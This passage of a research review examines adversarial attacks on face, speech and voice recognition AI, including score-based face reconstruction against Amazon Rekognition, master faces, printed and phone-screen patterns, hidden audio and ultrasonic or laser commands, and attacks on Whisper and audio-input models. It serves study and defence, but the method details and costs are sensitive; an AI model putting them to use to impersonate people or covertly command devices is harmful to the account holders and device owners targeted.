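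The guide also reports a test by the laboratory iBeta, which ran Rekognition at a threshold of 95 on clear, well-lit photos of six demographic groups. In the group with the worst result, the service correctly rejected 99.99988% of pairs of strangers, which leaves about 1.2 false matches per million pairs. A threshold of 99 is stricter, so on photos of that quality it should falsely match fewer than about one pair of strangers in a million.

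### How scores locate a hidden face

The oldest way to exploit scores is trial and error. The attacker submits a face, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the score goes up. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) describes the first recovery of recognisable faces from similarity scores alone, without any knowledge of the network or its templates. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) had already found that rounding the scores did not stop an evolutionary search, a form of trial and error that creates new faces from the best earlier ones. Trial and error is slow, though, and according to Kim and colleagues the 2021 method needed 50,000 queries per face.

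Kim and colleagues built on a 2024 method from the same laboratory that submits a fixed set of 100 faces, whoever the target is. Each score sᵢ gives one equation about the target's unknown template y, sᵢ ≈ xᵢ · y, where xᵢ is the submitted face's template in the attacker's own model. Templates there have 512 numbers, so 100 equations cannot determine y. They do determine its shadow, the part of y that lies along the 100 known directions. If those directions are at right angles to one another, the shadow is easy to calculate:

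ŷ = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀

The cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true template is the square root of s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₀². If faces were spread evenly over the sphere, the squares would add up to about 100/512, or 0.195, and the cosine would be about 0.44, below the ArcFace threshold of 0.54.

Face templates vary much more in some directions than in others, so 100 well-chosen directions capture more of a face than 100 arbitrary ones. Kim and colleagues found the directions of greatest variation in a large public photo collection and made query faces whose templates point along them. They then produced a face from the estimated template using an inverse model, a network trained to turn templates back into pictures.

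Their main contribution was measuring where the 2024 method lost accuracy. Against an open model trained on different data from the attacker's, the reconstructed faces had an average similarity of 0.33 to the target, and only about 0.2% reached the threshold of 0.52. Giving the attacker the target model itself raised the average to 0.46, because it removed the differences in how the two models scored similarity between faces. Assuming a perfect inverse model raised it to 0.53, and using the better directions raised it to 0.64, with more than 97% of faces passing.

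A real attacker cannot remove the first two losses entirely, but Kim and colleagues reduced both. To correct for disagreement between the models, they had the service score the 100 query faces against one another and compared those scores with their own model's scores. They also designed a better inverse model. When they fed its pictures back into the attacker's network, the similarity to the intended template was 0.98, compared with 0.88 for the earlier design.

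The test on Rekognition used 3,000 photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of news pictures. The table gives the share of reconstructed faces that Rekognition matched with the target at each threshold.

| Method, with 100 score queries per target | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method, reproduced | 21.13% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
| With the correction for the service's model | 70.89% | 48.98% | 2.83% |
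| With better query faces instead | 99.60% | 97.37% | 46.68% |
| With both | 99.67% | 98.20% | 56.10% |
| With both and the new inverse model | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |

At Amazon's recommended setting for public safety, the number of successes in 3,000 photos rose from about ten to 2,784. Success rates were 95.24% and 96.87% on two other photo collections, and five separately trained versions of the inverse model all exceeded 90%, so the result does not depend on the choice of photos or a lucky training run. Of the individual improvements, the better query faces made the largest difference. At thresholds of 80 and 90, 60 queries were nearly always enough. At 99, success was low until about 50 queries and then climbed steeply.

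Raising the threshold from 80 to 99 would have stopped the 2024 attack nearly every time, but it lowered the new attack's success rate by only seven percentage points. Kim and colleagues paid about 20 cents in fees for the new attack's first target and 10 cents for each one after that.

### Open models at one in a million

Rekognition's scores do not reveal its exact false match rate, so Kim and colleagues also tested three open models at a false match rate of one in a million. The attack succeeded against 32.63% of targets on the model least similar to the attacker's own, and against 89.27% and about 85% on the other two. Both of these higher rates exceeded the 76.83% that the attack achieved on the attacker's own model. Kim and colleagues explain that these two models represent faces using fewer directions, so the same 100 queries capture more of each face.

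The method depends on different models treating the same faces as similar. When Kim and colleagues attacked a model designed to arrange faces differently from public models, the success rate fell to 0.13%.

ArcFace's threshold for a false match rate of one in a million may be too high. Each tenfold cut in the rate raised the threshold by about 0.06, until the last cut, from one in 100,000 to one in a million, raised it from 0.31 to 0.54. Only about eight pairs of strangers in each sample determine that last threshold. A likely explanation for the jump is that a few of these "strangers" are the same person filed under two names. If so, the actual false match rate at 0.54 is below one in a million, and the attack passed a stricter test than the stated rate implies.

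At this strict threshold, on a collection of photos taken years apart, the model that best resisted the attack accepted a real second photo of the same person only 32.03% of the time. It accepted the attack's reconstructed face 50.33% of the time.

### Who could use the scores

Kim and colleagues submitted their pictures as files and did not attack any system in public use. At a door or in a banking app, an attacker would have to show the face to a camera and get past any liveness check. The pictures were only 128 by 128 pixels, although Rekognition's face detector accepted all of them. When the researchers used a different inverse model, which generates faces at 512 by 512 pixels, the success rate at a threshold of 99 fell to 53.92%.

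The pictures barely resemble the people they match, so a human reviewer comparing the two faces would see different people. Amazon's advice for police therefore provides a safeguard that the threshold alone does not.

The hardest requirement to meet is access to scores against the enrolled face. An ordinary user of a banking app never sees them, and an operator can withhold them from anyone outside the organisation, but Kim and colleagues point out that a developer with access to the raw output would still see them. An attacker who already has a good photo of the victim has less reason to use the method, because the photo would probably score highly. The method is most useful to someone who can read scores for an account but does not know what its owner looks like.

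In a police search, an officer submits the picture and sees the results. The suspect does not see the scores and may not know that the search took place. Most suspects also want to avoid a match, while this method produces one. Someone could use it to direct suspicion at another person, but only if they could read the police system's scores and get a false picture into the investigation. The result for a threshold of 99 is therefore weak evidence of whether a wanted person can escape a search.

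Rekognition is an imperfect stand-in for police systems. The AWS service terms place a moratorium on police departments using its face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. When law enforcement agencies do use it in investigations, the terms require a trained person to review the evidence independently before any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. Agencies also may not follow official advice on thresholds. One sheriff's office, quoted in a Canadian parliamentary hearing published by openparliament.ca, said that it did not set a threshold.

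Other insiders don't need scores. *AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) considers an employee who wants an accomplice to pass through the company's face recognition gate under the employee's name. Some companies let staff send in new photos for the database. The employee alters a photo of the accomplice until it matches both of them, then submits it as a photo of themselves. The accomplice can then use the gate with a bare face and pass a liveness check.

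In an example on the Chinese service Aliyun, the accomplice's face scored below 15% against three stored photos of the employee, and a match in a search required 67.87%. The altered picture scored 72%, 73% and 69% against the same photos, just enough to meet the 69% that Aliyun recommends for adding a picture to someone's record. A second, unaltered photo of the accomplice then scored 70% against the altered one. Huang et al. report that their pictures also outperformed those made with earlier methods on Tencent's service and on Face++, another Chinese service. They argue that the picture would get past the administrator because the changes are hard to see. But the picture still shows the accomplice's face, so this works only if the administrator checks its quality and not whose face it is.

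### Faces that match many people

An outsider gets only a few attempts, each answered yes or no. The usual way to measure this risk is to assume a "zero-effort impostor", someone who simply tries other people's faces. Their chance of success is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the false match rate, so five attempts at a rate of one in 10,000 give a 0.05% chance.

A master face, a single artificial face that matches many people, is meant to improve on these odds. Such faces can exist because templates crowd together in some parts of the sphere, so a face placed there has more neighbours within matching distance. A few years ago, researchers found master faces by feeding a face generator many inputs, then producing new inputs from those whose faces matched the most people.

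Later studies judged master faces ineffective for several reasons. The search often produced mediocre faces. A face that matched many people in one model usually failed in another, so it did not help an attacker who could not inspect the target's model. Some early successes were against models already outdated at the time. Against modern models, master faces did no better than a zero-effort impostor.

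Paik, Hwang and colleagues (2026) revived the idea of MasterFace attacks in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*. Their starting point is that many businesses rent face recognition from a cloud provider, and the provider's name is often public. An attacker can open an account with the same provider and study its model using photos of other people, without accessing the target's system. Two of the researchers had also worked on the score-based attack.

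Given photos of 93,431 people and, say, five attempts, they first choose five points on the sphere so that as many people as possible lie within matching distance of at least one. Finding the best possible set would take too long, so they use a greedy method, which picks the point that covers the most people, then the one that adds the most new people, and so on. When choosing from a list of candidate points, this method provably covers at least 63% as many people as the best choice from that list.

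This requires templates, which the provider does not reveal. The attacker can instead buy scores for pairs of their own photos and use them to recover the templates up to an unknown rotation. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the hidden templates and S the table of their cosines, so that S = AᵀA. Any matrix L that satisfies LᵀL = S is a rotated copy of A. The rotation does not affect the attack because it does not change which faces are close together. The attacker picks the points in the rotated space, calculates what score any photo would get against them, and uses the 2024 score-based method to produce the pictures.

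Paik and colleagues tested this on open models and on Rekognition, using the people in LFW and the 10,572 people in the CASIA-WebFace collection as victims. The table shows the share of victims that random faces and master faces each matched.

| System and victims | Attempts | False match rate | Random faces | Master faces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace (open model), LFW | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.50 |
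| ElasticFace, CASIA-WebFace | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.010% | 0.040% | 4.00 |
| Rekognition, LFW | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 6.57 |
| Rekognition, CASIA-WebFace | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.014% | 1.75 |
| Rekognition, LFW | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.78 |
| Rekognition, CASIA-WebFace | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.332% | 1.039% | 3.13 |

The headline figure of 9.5 times comes from an open model with five attempts and is based on very few matches. The LFW test has 6,000 pairs of photos, so 0.076% is at most nine victims. On Rekognition, the tests with the highest and lowest ratios used the same number of attempts and the same false match rate, and differed only in the collection of victims. The results for 30 attempts are more dependable. On CASIA-WebFace, master faces matched about 110 people and random faces about 35.

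The improvement on Rekognition was therefore about threefold, and most of it came from tailoring the faces to the provider. In the last test in the table, random faces matched 0.332% of victims, master faces made with an open model alone matched 0.568%, and tailored ones matched 1.039%. Buying the scores cost about $100, which the attacker pays only once.

A one in 100 chance is poor for getting into a particular account, but the odds are much better at a door that opens for many people. If 100 employees were enrolled and the comparisons were independent, 30 master faces would get through about 65% of the time at the threshold in the last row, compared with 28% for 30 random faces. However, such a system would normally use a stricter threshold, and Paik and colleagues did not test any rate below one in 100,000.

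Paik and colleagues' master faces for Rekognition looked like white men but also matched women and people who were not white. The researchers attribute this appearance to the web photos the method relies on, in which white men are over-represented. They too submitted files directly, so the attack has not yet been tested with a camera or a liveness check.

### Printed patterns and phone screens

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, tested a physical attack on a commercial face identification service and recorded it in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The team obtained a valid account and queried the service to find out which people it could name. They trained a surrogate model on public data and used it to calculate a pattern that would still work when the angle or lighting changed. They then printed the pattern and placed it in front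 of the camera, and the service mistook one person for another as intended.

The exercise shows that an attack planned on a surrogate model can still work when it is printed on an object and used against a commercial service. MITRE published the steps but no success rate, so readers can't tell whether the pattern worked nearly every time or once in many attempts. The valid account was also an advantage, since someone walking past a police camera can't query the system to find out whose faces it can identify.

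Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked an off-the-shelf face recognition camera without using an account. Their attack, DiPA, displays a pattern on a phone that the user holds near their mouth. They calculated each pattern from the user's photo with three open models and never queried the camera. A phone screen avoids the colour errors of printing and lets the attacker change the pattern immediately.

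For each method, five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, for a total of 125 attempts. The aim was dodging, so an attempt succeeded if the camera did not name the right person. Two versions of DiPA succeeded 56% and 48% of the time, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier patterns shown on the same phone. The camera still detected a face, and it recognised the volunteers correctly when the screen was black, white or filled with a random pattern, so the phone hiding part of the face does not by itself explain the failures.

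The version that kept the pattern smooth did better, although Leonenkova and colleagues had argued that a screen makes smoothing less necessary. With only five volunteers, the gap of ten attempts between the two versions may be chance. The advantage over the earlier patterns is larger, but the sample is too small to say how the method would work for other people or cameras.

Leonenkova and colleagues also measured similarity on Face++, where DiPA improved little on the earlier patterns. The average score between a person's clean and altered pictures was 0.755 for the smooth version and between 0.784 and 0.804 for the earlier patterns. They did not report how many altered pictures scored below a threshold, so the result does not show that anyone would escape recognition by Face++.

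The test scenario was a door that fails to recognise an authorised user, who would be left outside. Dodging recognition is more useful to someone on a watchlist, but that person would have to hold a lit phone to their mouth in view of the camera.

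## Experiments on speech recognition with hidden commands and altered transcripts

Some researchers alter an ordinary recording so that people hear one sentence and speech recognition software transcribes another. Others make commands that people nearby cannot understand, or cannot hear at all, and play them to phones and smart speakers.

### How a recogniser turns sound into text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second of speech. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that was among the best of its time, turns this list into text. DeepSpeech divides the recording into 50 frames a second and measures how much energy each frame has at each pitch. A network then goes through the frames in order and gives each one a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank, which stands for no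 new letter.

The software has to get from 50 guesses a second to a sentence without knowing in which frame each letter begins. It merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Many sequences usually give the same text. Take a recording of just three frames with these probabilities:

| Frame | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
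| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Five sequences reduce to "no": n-n-o, n-o-o, n-blank-o, blank-n-o and n-o-blank. Multiplying the probabilities along each sequence and adding up the results gives the probability of "no":

0.084 + 0.126 + 0.210 + 0.056 + 0.054 = 0.53

The same sum can be computed for any text that fits in the recording, including a sentence nobody spoke. It changes smoothly with the sound, so an attacker who has the network can compute how to alter every number in the recording to make a chosen sentence more probable. Developers do much the same calculation when they train the network, but they adjust its weights instead of the recording. Both the attacker and the developers minimise the negative logarithm of the sum, called the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is about 0.63 for "no".

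Other recognisers assemble text differently. Kaldi, an open-source toolkit, combines a network that estimates which speech sounds each frame contains with a search for the most likely sequence of words. Whisper, a large OpenAI model trained on about 680,000 hours of audio, writes text piece by piece, basing each piece on both the sound and the text so far. These differences matter much more to an attacker who has only a surrogate model than to one who has the target model itself.

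### Choosing the words

Carlini and Wagner looked for the quietest change that would make DeepSpeech output a chosen text. If x is the recording, δ the change and t the text, the problem is:

minimise |δ|² + c × CTC loss(x + δ, t), keeping dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

|δ|² is the sum of the squared changes, and the constant c sets how much weight the search gives to the chosen text. The last part limits loudness. Carlini and Wagner measured a sound's level in decibels (dB) as 20 times the logarithm of its largest number, so a limit of τ = −20 means that the change peaks at a tenth of the recording's own peak. The attacker starts with a loose limit, tightens it whenever the search succeeds, and stops when the search finds no further solution.

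Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from a public collection and randomly picked ten wrong sentences for each. DeepSpeech transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings as the chosen sentences. On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about a thirty-fifth as high. They compare this with the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. For 95% of the recordings, the difference ranged from 15 to 45 decibels. A change only 15 decibels quieter peaks at nearly a fifth of the recording's peak, which many listeners would notice. Each altered recording took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card.

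Each extra character in the target sentence required changes about 0.1 decibels louder. Making DeepSpeech output nothing was easier, and changes more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech were enough. Making it transcribe classical music with no speech as a chosen sentence required changes only 20 decibels quieter than the music.

A single step along the gradient is often enough to make an image recognition system err. In speech recognition, Carlini and Wagner found that a single step could make a transcript wrong but could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first, then levelled off long before the target text appeared, because the conversion of audio into frames and the network's memory of earlier frames make the system's response strongly non-linear. An attacker who wants particular words therefore has to take many small steps.

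The attacker in this experiment had the network's weights and could feed files straight into it. Even so, random noise too faint to change the transcript of an ordinary recording undid the attack. Carlini and Wagner could make altered recordings that survived such noise, or MP3 compression, but the changes had to be about 10 or 15 decibels louder. The altered recordings did not work when played through a speaker to a microphone. Better recognisers have since replaced DeepSpeech, but later attacks that aim for a chosen transcript mostly use this objective function with added terms.

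### Hiding the change under louder sounds

Limiting the loudness of an added sound only roughly controls whether people hear it, because a loud sound makes fainter sounds at nearby pitches inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not miss. An attacker can instead add sound where the recording will mask it.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to limit their changes to the audio. Before altering a recording, they calculated where the target words would fit best. They attacked the speech recognition system Kaldi and found signs in an Amazon Echo's firmware that the Echo used it too. When they had full knowledge of the model and fed it audio files directly, the attack succeeded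 in up to 98% of cases and took less than two minutes for ten seconds of audio. In their listening test, nobody could make out the hidden text, and people understood the original words as well as in the unaltered recordings.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put masking directly into the objective:

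minimise loss(x + δ, t) + α × (average, over all pitches, of max(level of δ − masking threshold of x, 0))

The added term is zero wherever the change stays below the masking threshold, so the change can be quite strong where the recording masks it. Such a change was difficult to find from scratch, so Qin and colleagues first found a small change that fooled the recogniser, as Carlini and Wagner had done, and then reshaped it with no limit on overall loudness. Every 20 steps, they raised α if the attack still worked, which pushed more of the change below the threshold. If the attack had stopped working, they lowered α.

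"Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition" describes an attack on Lingvo, a Google recogniser, that uses masking, which hides the changes to a recording beneath its louder sounds. In a test on 1,000 sentences from audiobooks, Lingvo output the attacker's sentence word for word every time, although it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered sentences without an error. Online workers wearing headphones heard noise in 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the originals, a difference that could be due to chance. They heard noise in 66% of recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When workers could compare an altered recording with its original, they picked the original as the more natural one 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Masking therefore works well on a victim, who would hear only the altered version.

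### Getting through a room

An over-the-air attack has to survive echoes. Each sound that leaves a loudspeaker reaches the microphone directly and then again, later and weaker, from the walls and furniture. The microphone records

y(n) = h(0)·x(n) + h(1)·x(n − 1) + h(2)·x(n − 2) + …

where x is the sound played and h, the room impulse response, is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker made a single click. An echo half as loud that arrives a twentieth of a second late, after travelling about 17 metres further, adds half of every number to the one 800 places later. A change tuned to exact values does not survive this.

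Attackers account for room echoes by averaging over many simulated conditions, as the makers of adversarial glasses did for head movements. In each round, the search picks a simulated room at random, applies its echoes to the altered recording, and adjusts the alteration to make the target sentence more probable after the echoes. Qin and colleagues drew from 1,000 simulated rooms, then tested 100 recordings in 100 new simulated rooms. Recordings made without this step never worked in the new rooms, while those made with it succeeded 63% to 65% of the time, or about 50% when the search also used masking.

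Recordings that combined masking with room simulation lost much of their concealment. Listeners heard noise in 83% of them, compared with 6% of the originals. Qin and colleagues also state that their recordings do not yet work fully over the air in real rooms.

In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) tested attacks on the speech recogniser Kaldi in real rooms, with full knowledge of the model. They played each recording five times in a laboratory of about 8 by 7 metres, with the microphone about three metres from the loudspeaker. An attack counted as successful only if Kaldi output the target sentence exactly. In the best setting, 5 of 20 recordings succeeded. When they adjusted the room so that sounds took 0.65 seconds to fade instead of 0.42, the same method failed on all 20. A version that simulated longer echoes succeeded with 2 of 20 in both conditions, but its added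 noise had about half the power of the original speech.

With masking, at most 2 of 20 recordings worked. In each of three other rooms, one or two of 20 worked when the loudspeaker faced the microphone. One recording worked from outside an office, through an open door. Knowing the laboratory's dimensions helped the attackers little, since the tailored and general versions each succeeded with 6 of 60 recordings of speech, music and birdsong.

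Schönherr and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only one recording that works and can calculate many to choose from. That is fair, but the attacker also needs Kaldi's exact model and a way to find the working recording before the victim hears the failed ones. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi combined masking and echoes in a single search, with a neural network generating new echoes as it runs. They also tested over the air and with listeners.

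### Commands played to phones and smart speakers

Attacks on real devices began with a simpler method that needs no gradient. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) took a command spoken by a computer voice, extracted only the sound features that recognisers typically use, rebuilt a sound from those features, and added noise. This removed much of what people rely on to understand speech. They kept more detail if Google's recogniser failed to transcribe the result, and less if a person could still understand it.

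The researchers played three commands over recorded background noise in a conference room, with a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 about three metres from the speakers. Each figure for the phones comes from 40 attempts. To measure how much people understood, they tested online workers, who could replay the sounds and earned extra for correct answers.

| Command | Phones, clear version | Phones, hidden version | People, clear version | People, hidden version |
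|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

On average, the phones obeyed 85% of clear commands and 60% of hidden ones. The distortion failed to hide "Call 911" from people, who understood the distorted version slightly better than the clear one, perhaps because the phrase is so familiar. The phones usually missed the distorted version. Neither phone responded when the speaker was more than 3.5 metres away. Carlini and colleagues also made commands using full knowledge of a recogniser, and report that people could not understand these. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) criticised such attacks for depending on one particular model and on specific microphones and speakers, and set out to remove both limits.

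Ultrasound avoids the problem of what people understand, because they hear nothing. The method exploits the microphone, whose output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it. It is closer to A·s + B·s², where s is the incoming sound and B is small. The attacker sends a tone above 20,000 hertz, the upper limit of human hearing, and varies its strength in step with the command m(t):

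s(t) = (1 + m(t)) × cos(2πft)

Squaring this gives two parts, one around twice the frequency f, which the device filters out, and one that varies slowly:

½(1 + m(t))² = ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²

The middle term is the spoken command at its normal pitch, and it is now inside the device although nobody in the room heard it.

Zhang and colleagues' *DolphinAttack* (2017) used inaudible ultrasonic commands against Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice, Huawei's HiVoice, Cortana and Alexa. The commands made an iPhone start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported high success rates more than three metres from an Android phone and more than two metres from an Amazon Echo. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), a survey, cites later work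 that used an array of ultrasonic speakers to reach Alexa and Google devices from up to 7.6 metres. All of these attacks need special equipment near the victim. According to Schönherr and colleagues (2018), the attacker also has to tune the signal to the model of microphone.

In these attacks the recogniser transcribes the command correctly. The fault lies in the microphone, so a more accurate recogniser offers no protection. The same is true of Light Commands, a demonstration announced in 2019 that used a laser instead of sound. The researchers varied the brightness of a beam in step with a spoken command and aimed it at the microphone's opening, where the light produced the same electrical signal as a voice. They controlled devices running Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant from up to 110 metres away, including from another building. Some assistants now ask for a spoken PIN before risky actions,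 such as unlocking a door, which stops an attacker who can send any command but does not know the number.

CommanderSong (2018) altered songs so that Kaldi would recognise a command in them, which could let attackers reach many devices at once through radio or online video. The altered songs worked over the air, but Qin and colleagues note that the changes were substantial, and Schönherr and colleagues describe the over-the-air tests as limited and highly dependent on the speakers and recording devices. Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack from part of the same team, targeted Google Home, Amazon Echo and Cortana, whose models are secret. The researchers sent about 1,500 queries to a company's service to build a rough copy of its recogniser, then altered songs to fool both the copy and a stronger public model. For 98% of the commands, at least one altered song worked on the device, though this does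 not mean that each song had a 98% success rate. The attack was the clearest sign that algorithmically altered audio could control commercial products.

### Why audio attacks seldom transfer

Devil's Whisper needed its copies because altered sound that fools one recogniser usually has little effect on another. In face recognition, attacks often carry over from one model to another because well-trained models place the same faces close together. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found targeted attacks unlikely to transfer between real-world speech recognisers.

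Hidden commands are harder to carry over to an unknown recogniser than impersonation, partly because every word must be transcribed as intended, while an impersonator needs only one similarity score to pass a threshold. If each word of a six-word command had a 70% chance of carrying over, independently of the others, the whole command would carry over only about 12% of the time.

The models also differ in how they take in sound and produce text. Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two widely studied recognisers, work from the raw recording and assign a letter to each frame, much as DeepSpeech does in its last stage. Whisper works from a chart of energy at each pitch, so fine detail that fools the others may not reach its network. Whisper can also use surrounding words to override a few corrupted sounds.

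Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, add that a search over individual numbers in the recording tends to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. *TransferBreaker* (2026) likewise describes transfer in speech recognition as highly dependent on the models' architecture. It also identifies an exception that matters in practice. Many organisations train a public recogniser further on their own recordings, so an attacker can download a model closely related to theirs.

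### Whisper and models that take audio directly

Most recent attacks on large recognisers aim to spoil the transcript rather than insert chosen words. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

*Hearing the Unspoken* concerns live speech, where the attacker cannot hear a sentence before deciding how to disrupt it. Xie and colleagues have the attacker listen for a second or more, transcribe what was said, and ask a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the next words. A generator then uses the sound, the transcript and the prediction to produce three seconds of interference, with a hundredth of the power of the speech it covers. The target was Wav2Vec 2.0. These are its word error rates after one second of listening, compared with about 2% without interference:

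| Delay before the interference starts | With transcript and predicted words | With the sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.63% | 15.15% |
| 0.5 seconds | 16.26% | 19.57% |
| 1 second | 18.89% | 14.52% |

The headline figure of 35.6% assumes that the interference starts instantly, but producing it took 0.6 seconds on average. A real attacker should therefore expect results closer to those in the lower two rows, where the predictions helped in one case and hurt in the other. The predictions' role is also less clear than the researchers suggest. At zero delay, a version that received the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words did worse than the one with predictions, at 23.53%, so the method evidently does not work because of accurate forecasts.

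The interference carried over to HuBERT, with error rates of up to 19%, but not to Whisper. Whisper-small's error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4% under all four variants that Xie and colleagues tried. They ran every test on audio files and left over-the-air tests to future work.

Liao and colleagues had more success with Whisper by altering a description of each recording instead of the recording itself. The description came from WavLM, a network that represents speech by its sounds, and they changed it by up to 10%. A vocoder network then turned the altered description back into a recording. The team calculated the changes with Whisper-small alone and tested the altered recordings on other models as well. The attack raised Whisper-small's error rate from under 5% to 75%. The error rate was 53% on Whisper-large, 42% on Wav2Vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT. Across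 the models they tested, the method beat the best earlier attack by 26.6 percentage points on average.

These results weaken the view that audio attacks cannot transfer between types of recogniser. They do not show that hidden commands would work, because the attack only pushes the transcript away from the correct one and does not aim for a chosen sentence. The attacker also replaces the whole recording with resynthesised speech, which is possible with an uploaded file but not with a live voice. The 10% limit applies to WavLM's description of the speech rather than to what people hear, so the method relies on separate penalties for jitter and hiss to keep the speech natural.

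Another attack on Whisper uses the same short audio snippet for every recording. The snippet makes Whisper produce its end-of-text marker too early, so the transcript comes out empty. In Liao and colleagues' tests, it gave Whisper-small an error rate of 99.5%, meaning nearly every word was lost. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) examined whether such attacks could be made harder to hear and found that filtering out high frequencies might stop them.

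Many newer systems convert speech into tokens, which a language model reads much as it reads text. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) attacks this conversion, aiming to change the meaning and to transfer to other models. In one example, Whisper Large should have transcribed ten words about a woman who roams a park and wants to go home. Its transcript instead included the Olympics, a free world and three questions about whether people were having fun. The error rate was 250%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. Adding random noise to the same recording changed one word of the transcript.

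Assistants that take audio directly may never produce a transcript that anyone could check. *SoundBreak* (2026) tests attacks on models that take in sound, video and text together, and changes only the sound. The attacks reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9% on a set of questions about video clips, so the altered sound outweighed the unchanged video and written questions. The same weakness would be much more useful to an attacker in an assistant that can make purchases or unlock doors based on what it hears.

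### When a command needs to be hidden

Masking and ultrasound help an attacker only if someone might otherwise notice the command. Gilmer and colleagues object that hiding a command gains little if the victim is out or will hear the device reply. A clear recording of an ordinary voice would work just as well. Schönherr and colleagues noted in 2018 that Amazon's devices had already responded to a purchase command spoken in a television commercial. In the 2016 phone tests, clear commands worked 85% of the time and hidden ones 60%.

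Gilmer and colleagues' objection is a strong argument against hiding a command aimed at one empty house. It is weaker for a song or video that reaches thousands of homes, where a command that listeners could understand would soon draw complaints and get the recording removed. It also does not cover commands that have done their damage by the time the owner hears a reply, such as opening a malicious web page. Nor does it address the laser's ability to reach a device through a closed window, which helps an attacker whether or not anyone is home.

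Even when someone is present, the command may not have to be imperceptible. Gilmer and colleagues ask how much less suspicious a nearly perfect recording would be than a brief, unintelligible noise. The listening tests do not answer this question, because the workers wore headphones and knew to listen for something odd. People with a television on in the next room might ignore far more than 83% of those listeners did.

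Unlike hidden commands, attacks that alter transcripts must leave the speech understandable to people while making the software fail. Two people who want to keep a conversation out of an automatic transcript cannot replace it with a noise or a plain command. Recent attacks on Whisper are best suited to this goal. There is much less evidence that an attacker can make a current recogniser transcribe a chosen sentence.

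Attackers have another reason to alter a recording if an assistant checks who is speaking, because a command spoken clearly by a stranger would no longer be enough. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Carlini and Wagner's method to make DeepSpeech transcribe recordings of 109 people as "open the door". Two speaker recognition models still matched every altered recording to the right person, at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The test was easy in one respect, because the models compared each altered recording with its own original. The attack was again white-box and confined to audio files.

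## Experiments on speaker recognition and telephone voice checks

Banks and call centres use speaker verification to check that callers are who they claim to be. The software compares a template of the caller's voice with one made from the customer's enrolment recordings. Synthetic and replayed speech can pass this comparison, so suppliers of high-security voice checks have added a second model, a spoof detector that researchers call a countermeasure. It checks whether the sound came from a live speaker, regardless of whose voice it is.

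*Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) describes the strictest version of such a check. The caller has a few seconds to repeat a random phrase, and gets in only if the verifier accepts the voice, the spoof detector accepts the sound as live, and a speech recogniser finds the right words. The random phrase stops attackers who can only play back a recording of the victim. The system tells the caller only whether the attempt succeeded, and it typically locks the account after three or six failures. Less strict systems let the caller say anything (text-independent verification) or use the same passphrase every time (text-dependent verification).

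Researchers usually rate both models by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Many attack studies also use that threshold, which is loose for a bank because a verifier with an equal error rate of 1% would let in one stranger in 100 without any attack.

### Searching with scores

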